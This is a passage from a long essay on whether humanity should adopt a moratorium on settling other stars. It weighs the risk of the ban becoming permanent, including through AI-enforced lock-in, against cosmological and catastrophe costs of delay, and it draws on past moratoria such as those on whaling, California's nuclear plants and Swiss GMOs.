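A party might refuse forever to end the moratorium because its religion forbids expansion, or because being able to block others gives it power. In the 1990s, for example, the United States could use its veto to keep UN sanctions on Iraq in place. New technology could make such refusals last longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that leaders might live indefinitely and people might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change certain beliefs.

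A two-thirds rule would make it much harder for permanent opponents to keep the ban in place. At least seven of the 20 parties would have to oppose expansion to block it, and the chance of that is about 0.2% if each has a 10% chance of being an opponent. But the ban would also be easier to end by mistake. If each party is equally likely to vote either way, 14 or more will vote to end the ban about 6% of the time, compared with one in a million under unanimity. The outvoted parties might also refuse to accept the result.

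### Growing used to staying

Hanson's prediction that people would come to like a static world has some precedent in writing about aliens. Centauri Dreams (2017) quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who imagined a very long-lived species. Interstellar flight would be more dangerous than staying at home, so natural selection would favour individuals who cared most about living as long as possible. The species would develop "a profound commitment to stasis" and have little wish to settle other stars.

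Selection against adventurous people is weaker under a moratorium. If the ban keeps them at home, they don't die in space and can pass on their taste for adventure.

Habit could have a similar effect without any selection. A commenter on Overcoming Bias compares a static society to a fish debating whether to leave the ocean. The fish judges the idea by how well its body works in water, so it decides to stay. People whose institutions and moral ideas all developed under a ban might judge expansion by standards that suit life at home. More time for reflection would not correct this bias, because the society that produced it would be doing the reflecting.

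Those who stay behind may also gain little from expansion. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that colonies many light years away would almost always take more from their home system than they returned. The commenter adds that imperial Rome stopped expanding because conquest produced popular generals who threatened the emperor, and that Ming China built great ocean-going fleets and then turned inward. But China partly lifted its ban on private sea trade in 1567, so even a powerful state that has turned inward can later relax its restrictions.

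The length of the ban affects how likely it is to become permanent. Almost every adult would remember life before the five-year "deep reflection" that some supporters propose, but nobody would remember life before a 10,000-year ban unless people lived that long. Such long lives could help to end the ban, since people who had agreed to a temporary measure would still be alive to object.

### An enforcer with a stake in the ban

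Whoever enforces the moratorium may come to depend on it. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a world government would want to keep people at home. He expects stronger global governance within a few centuries, and thinks it will be used to manage economic competition, population growth and the drift of human values. Independent colonies could undo all of this. One that allowed unlimited population growth, for example, could outgrow everyone who had accepted limits. Colonies would also lower the status of the people who ran the central government.

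The government could try to control the colonies instead, but distance makes this very hard. Colonists who had to wait decades for an answer from Earth could not take an equal part in decisions, and a single group that broke free could spread without limit. Hanson therefore thinks the authorities may be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. He also notes that even when governments consistently fail, as in the war on drugs, the usual response is to give them more money and power.

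This worry differs from the one about the veto. The government in this account may have honestly promised a temporary ban, and it would not have to invent dangers. Colonies really would threaten its policies, and the better it governed, the more people would want to protect what it had achieved.

An enforcer could also extend its power little by little. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten such periods they would have ruled for 10,230 years, though at the start they could not have planned beyond the first decade.

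For this process to continue indefinitely, MacAskill's leaders would need to become more secure quickly enough for their total future risk of losing power to stay small. If each step has a 5% chance of failing, they have about a 60% chance of completing ten steps and an 8% chance of completing 50, so they will eventually lose power. But if the chance of failure halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of never losing it.

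### Rules that AI could keep in force

Human regimes have always ended eventually. Leaders die, officials stop believing in the cause, foreign armies invade and soldiers change sides. In *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022 and published by Forethought in 2023, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove most of these causes of change. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

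To preserve a rule forever, an institution must first preserve the rule's meaning. Written laws become ambiguous as the world changes, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that understands what the drafters wanted. Keeping copies in many places would protect it from accidents and decay. Suppose three copies each have a 1% chance of corrupting a given piece of data, and the majority decides which version is right. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. These figures hold only if errors are independent, so the copies need to be far apart.

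The AI systems that enforce the rule must also keep their original goals as they learn about a changing world. The institution could reset them often to a tested state, have fresh copies supervise the experienced ones, and ask many copies to vote on hard cases. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton on what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

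Some of these precautions could defeat the purpose of a moratorium. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any argument that might change their values, or stop philosophical progress altogether. If the ban was meant to last until people understood what was valuable, such an institution could prevent them from ever finding out.

Finally, the institution must prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, loyal AI systems could do all its essential work and, if necessary, watch every person individually. The paper's list of what such an institution would have to prevent includes unauthorised space travel, because people who escaped could build a rival civilisation. So even a regime with no view about settling the stars would have a reason to enforce the ban.

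Several countries could create a similar arrangement without a world government. MacAskill suggests that they could sign a treaty and build their military and police AI systems to uphold it, provided that each country could inspect the others' systems. This would make a moratorium much easier to trust, but if the treaty had no workable end clause, the countries might be unable to leave it even if they all regretted signing.

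The paper expresses confidence that information could be preserved and rebellion prevented, but less confidence that AI systems could keep the same goals indefinitely. It expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could give up economic growth and new technology. A permanent stay in the solar system may therefore be one of the easiest outcomes to lock in, at least until the sun makes Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.

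These claims are about what would be feasible, and they assume that people learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He reports that Hanson had criticised him on this point in Overcoming Bias. Hanson can consistently doubt that societies will stay stable for billions of years and fear a ban that lasts for thousands of years.

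Enforcement also has to succeed every time. One commenter on Overcoming Bias notes that people escape even from North Korea every year, and asks what kind of tyranny could keep that number at zero forever. Suppose the chance that someone launches an unstoppable probe is 1 in 10,000 each year. The ban then has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but practically no chance of lasting a million. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Human guards are very unlikely to achieve that, so a permanent ban would probably need AI to enforce it.

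### Keeping the ban temporary

Advocates of a moratorium can reply that Hanson's argument is a reason to limit the enforcer's powers to stopping launches, with no authority over births, trade or opinion. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias defends a similar arrangement for technology. Humanity would forbid only the most dangerous tenth of technologies and could unlock them by a two-thirds vote, while work on everything else continued. Society would keep changing, so people would have less reason to see stasis as ideal. But the commenter accepts that some technologies might stay locked for a million years or forever while humanity has "a nice time". A narrow ban may therefore also become permanent, even if it is much more pleasant than a world government.

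The parties could also write an end clause that the enforcer cannot alter, since the techniques that could preserve a ban could also preserve its expiry date. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For a moratorium, this could mean that the enforcer stops blocking launches as soon as a specified vote passes, and that independent AI systems check whether the enforcer is following the original text.

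Under such a clause, an enforcer that counts the votes or decides who may vote can control the result without changing the wording. The enforcer's designers would have to prevent this and also forbid it to shape voters' opinions. Another problem is that a clause nobody can alter can't be repaired if its terms become outdated. For example, a clause written in 2040 that requires a majority of "living humans" could become meaningless if most people later exist as software. One solution is to let the parties amend the clause by a vote in which the enforcer has no part, but any power to amend it also gives opponents of expansion a way to delay the end of the ban.

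A short ban gives all these mechanisms less time to work. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance were 0.1% a year, for example, it would add up to about 1% over ten years and 63% over 1,000. The risk that a ban becomes permanent is therefore a much stronger objection to MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate than to a period of reflection that people finish in a decade with AI's help.

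Some advocates accept this risk and argue that a permanent ban would still be better than a ruinous race. Hanson's own early work gives them some support. *Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) modelled how selection would shape the behaviour of colonists at an expanding frontier, including how long they stayed in each place and how fast they sent out new probes. In a later exchange with him on Overcoming Bias, one commenter accepted that a race does seem to make colonisation too fast in this scenario.

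Whether a ban that might become permanent is better than a race depends on what people value. Suppose an orderly settlement after the ban is worth 100, a race is worth R, and staying in the solar system permanently is worth S. If the ban has a probability p of never ending, it is worth 100(1 − p) + pS, ignoring losses from delay. Someone who values resources in proportion to their amount will put S close to zero, because the solar system contains very little of what is within reach. If a race would waste a tenth of the resources, R is 90, and this person should support the ban only if p is below 10%. If a race would destroy 60% of the value, the limit rises to 60%.

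Someone who mainly wants people to live well might put S at 80. With R at 90, they should accept any p below 50%. They would prefer a guaranteed permanent stay to a race only if R were below 80. The person who values resources proportionally would prefer it only if a race were likely to destroy almost everything or produce so much suffering that its total value was negative. The claim that staying home beats a race is therefore plausible to people with modest aims or a great fear of catastrophe, but not to everyone.

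### If people keep choosing to stay

Suppose the end clause works and the enforcer is honest. Every 20 years people vote freely on whether to end the moratorium, and a large majority always votes to keep it. After 10,000 years nobody has left the solar system.

Ord's work suggests that this could still be a catastrophe. *What is lock-in* quotes his description of a "desired dystopia", in which people want the world they have but "are misguided and the world falls far short" of what they could have achieved. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody forces it on anyone. If lives elsewhere could be as good as lives at home, a society that never expands gives up almost all the good it could have done, and the people who would have lived elsewhere have no vote in that decision.

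In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would create unacceptable risks to civilisation and perhaps to the human species, including interplanetary war. If he is right, people who vote to stay have understood their situation correctly. Crawford, who summarises this argument in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that suitable political institutions could reduce the risks. Someone might also choose to stay for moral reasons. On a critical-level view, for example, a galaxy full of barely happy people is worse than an empty one.

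Continuing the moratorium might also be compatible with what *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) calls "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, with many futures still open and careful reflection behind its major decisions. A society that votes every 20 years might fit that description for a long time. It would no longer fit if the votes became a formality, or if so many galaxies had moved out of reach that little remained to decide.

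The usual definition of lock-in doesn't settle the dispute. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. They acknowledge that this covers both a society that rashly fixes its current best guess forever and a thoughtful one that remains open to change but has already considered the arguments. Since either society could vote to stay for the 500th time, the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

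How voters formed their views is more informative than how often they voted. MacAskill warns that a future regime could design its citizens to approve of it, and would then have no need to watch or threaten them. Five hundred votes by such citizens would be no better evidence than one. A vote to stay would be stronger evidence if the voters had been raised in very different ways and had access to the best arguments for leaving.

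A permanent moratorium matters only because it stops people who would otherwise leave, and even a fair vote doesn't settle whether the majority may keep stopping them. That depends on the majority's reasons. If one careless colony could trigger vacuum decay, the majority is protecting its own lives and can reasonably refuse to let anyone leave for as long as the danger lasts. If it merely thinks that life in space is a poor one, it is imposing its taste on others, which repeated votes don't make any fairer.

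## What waiting costs

Even a moratorium that ends on schedule causes losses. While it lasts, starlight goes unused, galaxies drift out of reach, and everyone stays exposed to whatever could destroy a single solar system. A moratorium is worth having only if people gain more from a better decision than they lose by waiting.

### Bostrom's count of lost lives

The best-known estimate of the loss comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). It covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which Bostrom took to contain 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10^29 a second.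 A more cautious version assumes ten billion biological humans per star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so we would lose only a small fraction of that time by waiting some decades, but all of it by going extinct. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. This holds if the resources stay usable for at least a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million.

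Bostrom's count may also overstate the loss from delay, because many of the lives he counts as lost might only be postponed. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could do this would lose little by letting the stars shine unused for a while. Computing also takes less energy as the universe cools, so a civilisation might choose to wait anyway.

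### How fast galaxies pass out of reach

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent today at the speed of light can only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, and galaxies that recede too far can never be reached. Ord calculates that this radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction of the reachable volume lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. The usual figure of one part in five billion is a fair rounding. *Cosmological horizons* (2025) puts the radius at 16.59 billion light years, give or take 0.18 billion, which leaves the rate unchanged.

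Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, so roughly three slip away every year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies that slip away | Number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million |
| 1 billion years | 17% | 3 billion |

Ord rounds the last share up to 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity binds to ours, would remain within reach.

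Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but as Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020), "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". Almost any improvement made during the wait would outweigh the loss. For example, raising the average speed of probes from 99% to 99.1% of light speed would let them reach about 0.3% more volume, which would make up for more than 15 million years of waiting. The proportional loss is nearly the same for probes as slow as about 2% of light speed.

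### What new results on dark energy would change

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If the density never changes, w is −1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, has found signs that dark energy is weakening.

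The evidence that dark energy is changing falls short of a discovery, for which physicists usually require five sigma, or odds of roughly one in a few million that chance alone produced the result. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2.6 to 3.9 sigma, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars is added to the DESI data. According to *SPT-3G D1* (2026), two of the three catalogues now give less than three sigma, but *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a newer catalogue also points to change. Experts remain split. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted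 its data than the team is that its result is not a fluke.

If dark energy fades, waiting could put fewer galaxies out of reach. Ahmad and colleagues describe a model in which the acceleration is temporary and the expansion slows towards a halt without reversing. Ord notes that if w rises above −1/3, a traveller can eventually reach any number of galaxies, so a late start would put none of them permanently out of range. The formula that most researchers fit to the DESI data would also remove this limit, because its w climbs to large positive values in the future, according to *ΛCDM* (2025). But Ahmad and colleagues warn that this formula can give unphysical results far into the future, and they find only inconclusive to weak evidence for their own model.

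If dark energy is fading, the universe could instead collapse. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fit a model in which expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in about 20 billion. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) finds a 93.8% probability of eventual collapse in a similar model. That probability depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions, and the best-fitting solution doesn't collapse.

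A deadline 20 billion years away would hardly change the yearly loss. For a rough estimate, we can ignore changes in the size of space. Settlers who spread at a constant speed then reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, and each galaxy they reach is useful until the deadline. The total years of use, added up across all galaxies, therefore grows with the fourth power of the time available. Waiting one year out of 20 billion loses 4 parts in 20 billion, or one part in five billion, which happens to equal Ord's rate.

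On any of these forecasts, a 1,000-year moratorium would cause a loss of at most about two parts in ten million through cosmology, and the larger losses have other causes.

### Catastrophe while everyone lives in one system

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that something kills everyone in the solar system. That risk is 5,000 times Ord's estimate of the yearly loss from waiting, and over 1,000 years it adds up to 0.1%. Settlements around other stars would protect against some such disasters. Ord compares a civilisation with many settlements to a species, which can outlive any of its members.

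Only the risk that the moratorium adds should count against it. A launch today would provide no protection for perhaps 30 years, until settlers around the nearest stars had established themselves, so a five-year moratorium would delay the first secure backup from about year 30 to year 35. People could still settle Mars or the asteroids in the meantime, so the moratorium adds risk only from disasters that would reach every settlement around the sun but none around other stars. A hostile superintelligence with its own probes would not be such a disaster, because it could reach other stars too.

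Waiting could also reduce risk if an early launch would start a war, or if distant settlements could trigger the galaxy-wide dangers described earlier.

### Rival civilisations

If humanity waits, aliens may take the galaxies first. Robin Hanson and three co-authors developed this possibility in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). "Loud" or "grabby" aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy.

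Life on Earth probably had to pass several very unlikely evolutionary steps before it produced a technological species. Many planets will stay habitable far longer than Earth, which gives life on them more time to pass those steps, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and his co-authors explain our early arrival by proposing that loud aliens will fill the universe fairly soon and occupy the planets where later civilisations would have evolved. They estimate that we could meet such aliens in 200 million to 2 billion years.

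Competition from rivals gives a small reason to hurry. If both sides expand at the same speed and would otherwise meet after M years, a delay of T years moves the meeting point inward by a fraction T/(2M) of its distance. With rivals on every side, the delayed side loses a fraction of about 3T/(2M) of its volume. For a 1,000-year moratorium and a meeting in 200 million years, that is 0.00075%, or nearly 40 times the loss from the expansion of the universe. If the meeting is 2 billion years away, the loss to rivals is a tenth as large.

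The estimate relies partly on the fact that astronomers see no alien frontier. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this step, because machines might expand without producing signs visible from afar. Ord describes how a civilisation could do this on purpose, by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until its light could no longer warn anyone in time. Even if a civilisation didn't hide, a frontier moving at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after its first light. So a frontier might be much closer than Hanson's model implies. If it were a million years away, the loss from a 1,000-year delay would be about 0.15%.

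Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that the larger the region we hope to settle, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it by the time we could get there. Hurrying would not gain us the parts that others already hold. A galaxy full of flourishing aliens is also not obviously a loss, unless one values the galaxy only if humans hold it.

### The claims of people alive during the ban

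People alive during the moratorium might never see its benefits. If medicine does not cure ageing, nearly everyone who is an adult at the start of a 100-year ban will die before it ends. Even without ageing, accidents would kill people. If they killed 1 in 10,000 people a year, an invented rate, about 9.5% of the original population would die during a 1,000-year ban.

Most people living under a moratorium would not be materially deprived. The sun's output, shared among ten billion people, would give each about 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today. The ban would be harder on those who want to live under their own laws around another star, or who hope to use a whole galaxy's energy to prolong their lives. They may die before even a temporary ban ends.

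### A break-even rule

These losses can go into a single comparison. Let r be the share of resources that each year of waiting costs, c the added yearly chance of catastrophe, and q the yearly chance that the ban becomes permanent, through a veto or an entrenched enforcer, for instance. Let g be the proportional gain from deciding better after T years. Setting the value of immediate expansion at 1, waiting is worth about (1 + g) × e^(−(r + c + q)T), provided that catastrophe and a permanent ban are both worth nothing. Waiting pays if

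1 + g > e^((r + c + q)T).

For small losses, this means g must exceed roughly T times the sum of the three rates. The table uses Ord's value for r and invented values for the other two, one in a million for c and one in 10,000 for q. It shows the gain needed to offset each rate on its own.

| Length of ban | Resources lost | Added catastrophe | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
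| 100 years | 0.000002% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1% | 172% |

At these rates, the risk that the moratorium becomes permanent accounts for nearly all of the expected loss from waiting. A 10.5% gain is possible. If a moral error had a 20% chance of making immediate settlement worthless, and 1,000 years of reflection halved that chance, the expected value would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, a gain of 12.5%. A 10,000-year wait would be justified only if the result were almost three times as good as immediate expansion.

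Since q is a guess, the rule can't prove that 1,000 years is too long or too short, but it does show that advocates of a long moratorium should worry much more about the treaty's end clause than about receding galaxies. If better drafting cut q from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the gain needed to offset all three losses over 1,000 years would fall from about 10.6% to about 0.2%.

The answer also changes if staying in the solar system forever has some value. For someone who values it at 80% of immediate expansion, a gain of only about 2.2% is enough to justify the same 1,000-year wait at the original q.

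Gains from reflection probably shrink over time, so the moratorium should end once another year of reflection would add less value than another year of delay would lose. Suppose reflection could eventually improve the outcome by 50%, and each 50 years closes about 63% of the remaining gap. If delay loses a combined 0.1% of the future's value each year, the best time to stop is after about 97 years. At 0.01%, it is after 210 years. If receding galaxies were the only loss, it would be after about 870 years, even though galaxies would stay within reach for billions of years. On these assumptions, a million-year reflection makes sense only if people learn extremely slowly.

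### Moral views that reject the calculation

The rule suits people who add up the value of all future lives and count a life the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom says the view need not be strictly utilitarian, since the value could lie in friendship, character or beauty, as long as more of it is better.

Many people give no weight to creating additional lives. On such "person-affecting" views, an empty galaxy harms nobody, so r hardly matters. If nobody now alive could survive to use distant resources, they would lose little from a moratorium beyond their freedom to leave, and it could last for as long as it kept them safe. But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some of them survive below about 1%. Survivors might enjoy billions of subjective years, so a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh speed against safety. For people now alive, the risk of dying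 before the ban ends has the same effect as the risk that it becomes permanent. At the invented death rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a 1,000-year ban would have to improve their prospects by 10.5% to offset the risk of dying first, even if it were certain to end on time.

People with modest aims can reject the calculation for a different reason. If the solar system already offers almost everything they want, they lose little from a permanent ban and nothing noticeable from a long one, so they should decide how long a ban lasts based on safety alone.

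For someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year, each year of delay now reduces the value of settling the nearest stars by 1%, so the ban on settling them should be short unless reflection brings quick gains. But settlers couldn't reach Andromeda for at least 2.5 million years, and welfare that far in the future is worth practically nothing at this discount rate. Such a person wouldn't care whether the moratorium on other galaxies ever ended.

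On some other views, delay is a benefit until someone can show that the settlers' lives would be good enough. Critical-level theorists may expect settlement to make the universe worse, and those who mainly want to prevent suffering may fear that settlement would multiply it. Both groups may prefer a permanent ban to a careless launch.

Finally, some people think that only a real danger to others can justify confining anyone, so they would not extend the moratorium by even a year to get a better plan for distant galaxies.

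## How earlier moratoria ended or failed to end

The largest expected loss from a long moratorium comes from the risk that it never ends, but that estimate uses a guessed rate of 1 in 10,000 a year. Earlier moratoria provide some evidence. People have suspended whaling, mining, fishing and several kinds of research while they waited for a finding, an agreement or a date. They usually wrote down in advance what should end the ban, so we can compare the wording with what happened.

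### Commercial whaling

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission to keep whaling going. In the preamble to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), they agreed to conserve whales and thus "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The Commission sets catch limits by amending a Schedule to the treaty. Under Article III, these amendments need three-quarters of the members voting, while most other decisions need a simple majority.

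In 1982, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to cut all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* attributes the decision mainly to scientific uncertainty, which kept members from agreeing on safe limits, and to disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

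Only the first reason appears in the end clause, paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). The Commission must keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it had to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification", but the ban would continue if members decided nothing.

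The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years on a procedure for calculating safe catches from imperfect data. In the *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted that this procedure "completes the main scientific component" of a new system for managing whaling. But they would not use it until they had also agreed on inspectors, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and the legal text. These conditions were more than a pretext, because members had learned that the Soviet Union had left many whales, including blue whales, out of its reports. The procedure could not be relied on to keep catches safe if whalers lied about how many they killed.

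The talks on inspection went on for another 12 years. Members argued about how many observers to put on ships, how often whalers should report, whether to keep a DNA profile of every dead whale and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would make paragraph 10(e) invalid on a set day and allow whaling only in national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments rejected any link between finishing the inspection rules and lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan's own plan got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, when it needed 39 in favour to pass. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse.

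Members who thought whaling was wrong had little reason to finish the rules, because finishing them would have removed the official reason for the ban. The same could happen to an expansion moratorium if its text made safety the condition for ending it while many parties objected to expansion itself. Including the moral condition in the text as well would be more honest and would give the other side something to negotiate about.

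The moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The resolution could not have lifted the moratorium, because that requires an amendment to paragraph 10(e). If all 89 members voted, an amendment would need 67 votes, so 23 members could block it.

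The same threshold also makes new protections harder to adopt. Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* (2026) reports that a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which supporters have sought since the 1990s, again missed the majority it needed.

### How whaling countries got around the ban

The Convention gives governments several ways to avoid a moratorium. Under Article V, an amendment does not bind a government that objects to it in time. Norway and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium and never withdrew their objections, and Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 (Rockwell, 2013, *International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet*). Iceland left the Convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation. It promised not to resume commercial whaling while talks on the new rules made progress, unless the moratorium was not lifted within a "reasonable time" after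 the rules were completed. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation.

Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s and turned to Article VIII, which lets each government license its own nationals to kill whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits for its Antarctic programme were not for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. This matters for MacAskill's suggested space treaty, one version of which would allow only journeys that inspectors have verified as scientific. The inspectors are essential to that clause because governments have an obvious reason to be lenient when they judge their own missions.

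In 2018, in Florianópolis, Brazil, a majority of the Commission declared that its purpose was to conserve whales. Its earlier purpose had included the orderly development of the whaling industry. On 26 December, six days before the deadline for giving notice to leave the following June, Japan announced that it would withdraw, and it resumed commercial whaling in July 2019. This is at least one precedent for Hanson's worry that an enforcer's purpose might change during a ban, although here the change came from the members rather than their staff.

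Despite these exits, the moratorium achieved a lot. Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight* counts 6,718 whales killed in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, a fall of 82%. Governments reported 550 of the 2023 kills as catches under objections or reservations or as breaches of the rules, and countries outside the Commission killed another 294. Whale populations can survive losses of that size, but a ban on interstellar launches might fail completely even if it stopped 82% of them, because a single self-replicating probe could be enough to claim a galaxy.

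### Nuclear plants in California

California's moratorium on new nuclear power plants has lasted even longer. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) explains that the state stopped licensing and building new fission reactors in 1976, until the federal government solves the problem of radioactive waste. LegiScan's *Bill Text* specifies that the state's energy commission must find that "there exists a demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste, and that a federal agency has approved it. Either house of the legislature then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding.

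This test is much clearer than "sufficient reflection", because anyone can see that the United States has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel. But the people living under the ban can't satisfy the condition themselves. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the repository site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan and Congress stopped funding it in 2011. A dispute between other governments has thus kept California's ban in place into its 50th year.

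*Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that the state's lawmakers now worry much less about storing spent fuel than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. An end condition written in 1976 reflects what people feared then. If the drafters of an expansion moratorium made it depend on one hazard, such as vacuum decay, their successors might have to wait for an answer to a question that no longer worried anyone, or might be free to launch while a newer danger remained.

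California can at least repeal its condition by ordinary law. In February 2026 Assembly Member Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647 to exempt certain reactor designs, and Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) described the bill as effectively ending the ban. Davis Vanguard (2026) reported that an amendment turned it into a bill for a study days before a committee hearing that spring. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the amended bill requires the energy commission to assess by 1 July 2027 what advanced nuclear technology could contribute to the state. GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) lists the bill as signed into law, so the moratorium remains in force and California now has a deadline for a report, much as the whaling commission did in 1990.

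### Fixed dates in Switzerland and the Indian Ocean

A moratorium with a fixed term should be harder to prolong by accident, since someone has to act before the deadline to extend it. In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional provision that banned genetically modified organisms from farming for five years, except for research. Parliament has since extended the ban five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030. If it lasts until then, it will have been in force for just over 25 years.

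The first extension gave a national research programme time to finish. The programme reported on time, in 2012, and found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification as such. Parliament extended the ban anyway, because opposition had never depended entirely on whether the crops were safe. Many farmers saw no profit in them, many consumers didn't want to eat them, and later debates turned to how the law should treat newer methods of gene editing.

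Five renewals out of five are weak evidence of how likely the next one is. If each had an independent 90% chance of passing, all five would pass 59% of the time. At 70% each, they would still all pass 17% of the time. The deadlines did make a difference, though, because Parliament had to defend the ban afresh every few years. In 2021 it used the renewal to demand that the government propose how to admit some gene-edited plants. Paragraph 10(e) does not force the whaling commission to revisit its ban in this way.

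A moratorium can also lose its end date. According to a circular in the Marine Mammal Commission compendium, the whaling commission banned commercial whaling in the Indian Ocean in 1979, at first for ten years. In the Australian Treaty Series' *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989), the ban applies "until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise". The Commission later replaced that sentence with a promise to review the ban in 2002. According to a footnote in the Schedule, members agreed in 2002 to continue the ban "but did not discuss" whether to set another time for review.

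It thus took 23 years for a temporary ban to become one with no end date, and nobody discussed the last step. This is probably harmless for whales, but it is a reason to give an expansion moratorium an outer time limit that an ordinary renewal vote cannot remove.

### The Arctic fisheries agreement

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, and until recently ice made them almost impossible to fish. In 2018, before any commercial fishing had begun there, the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, signed the Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean. Each party promises to let its ships fish there commercially only under rules set by a regional fisheries body or by the parties together. Meanwhile, they run a joint research programme to find out what lives there.

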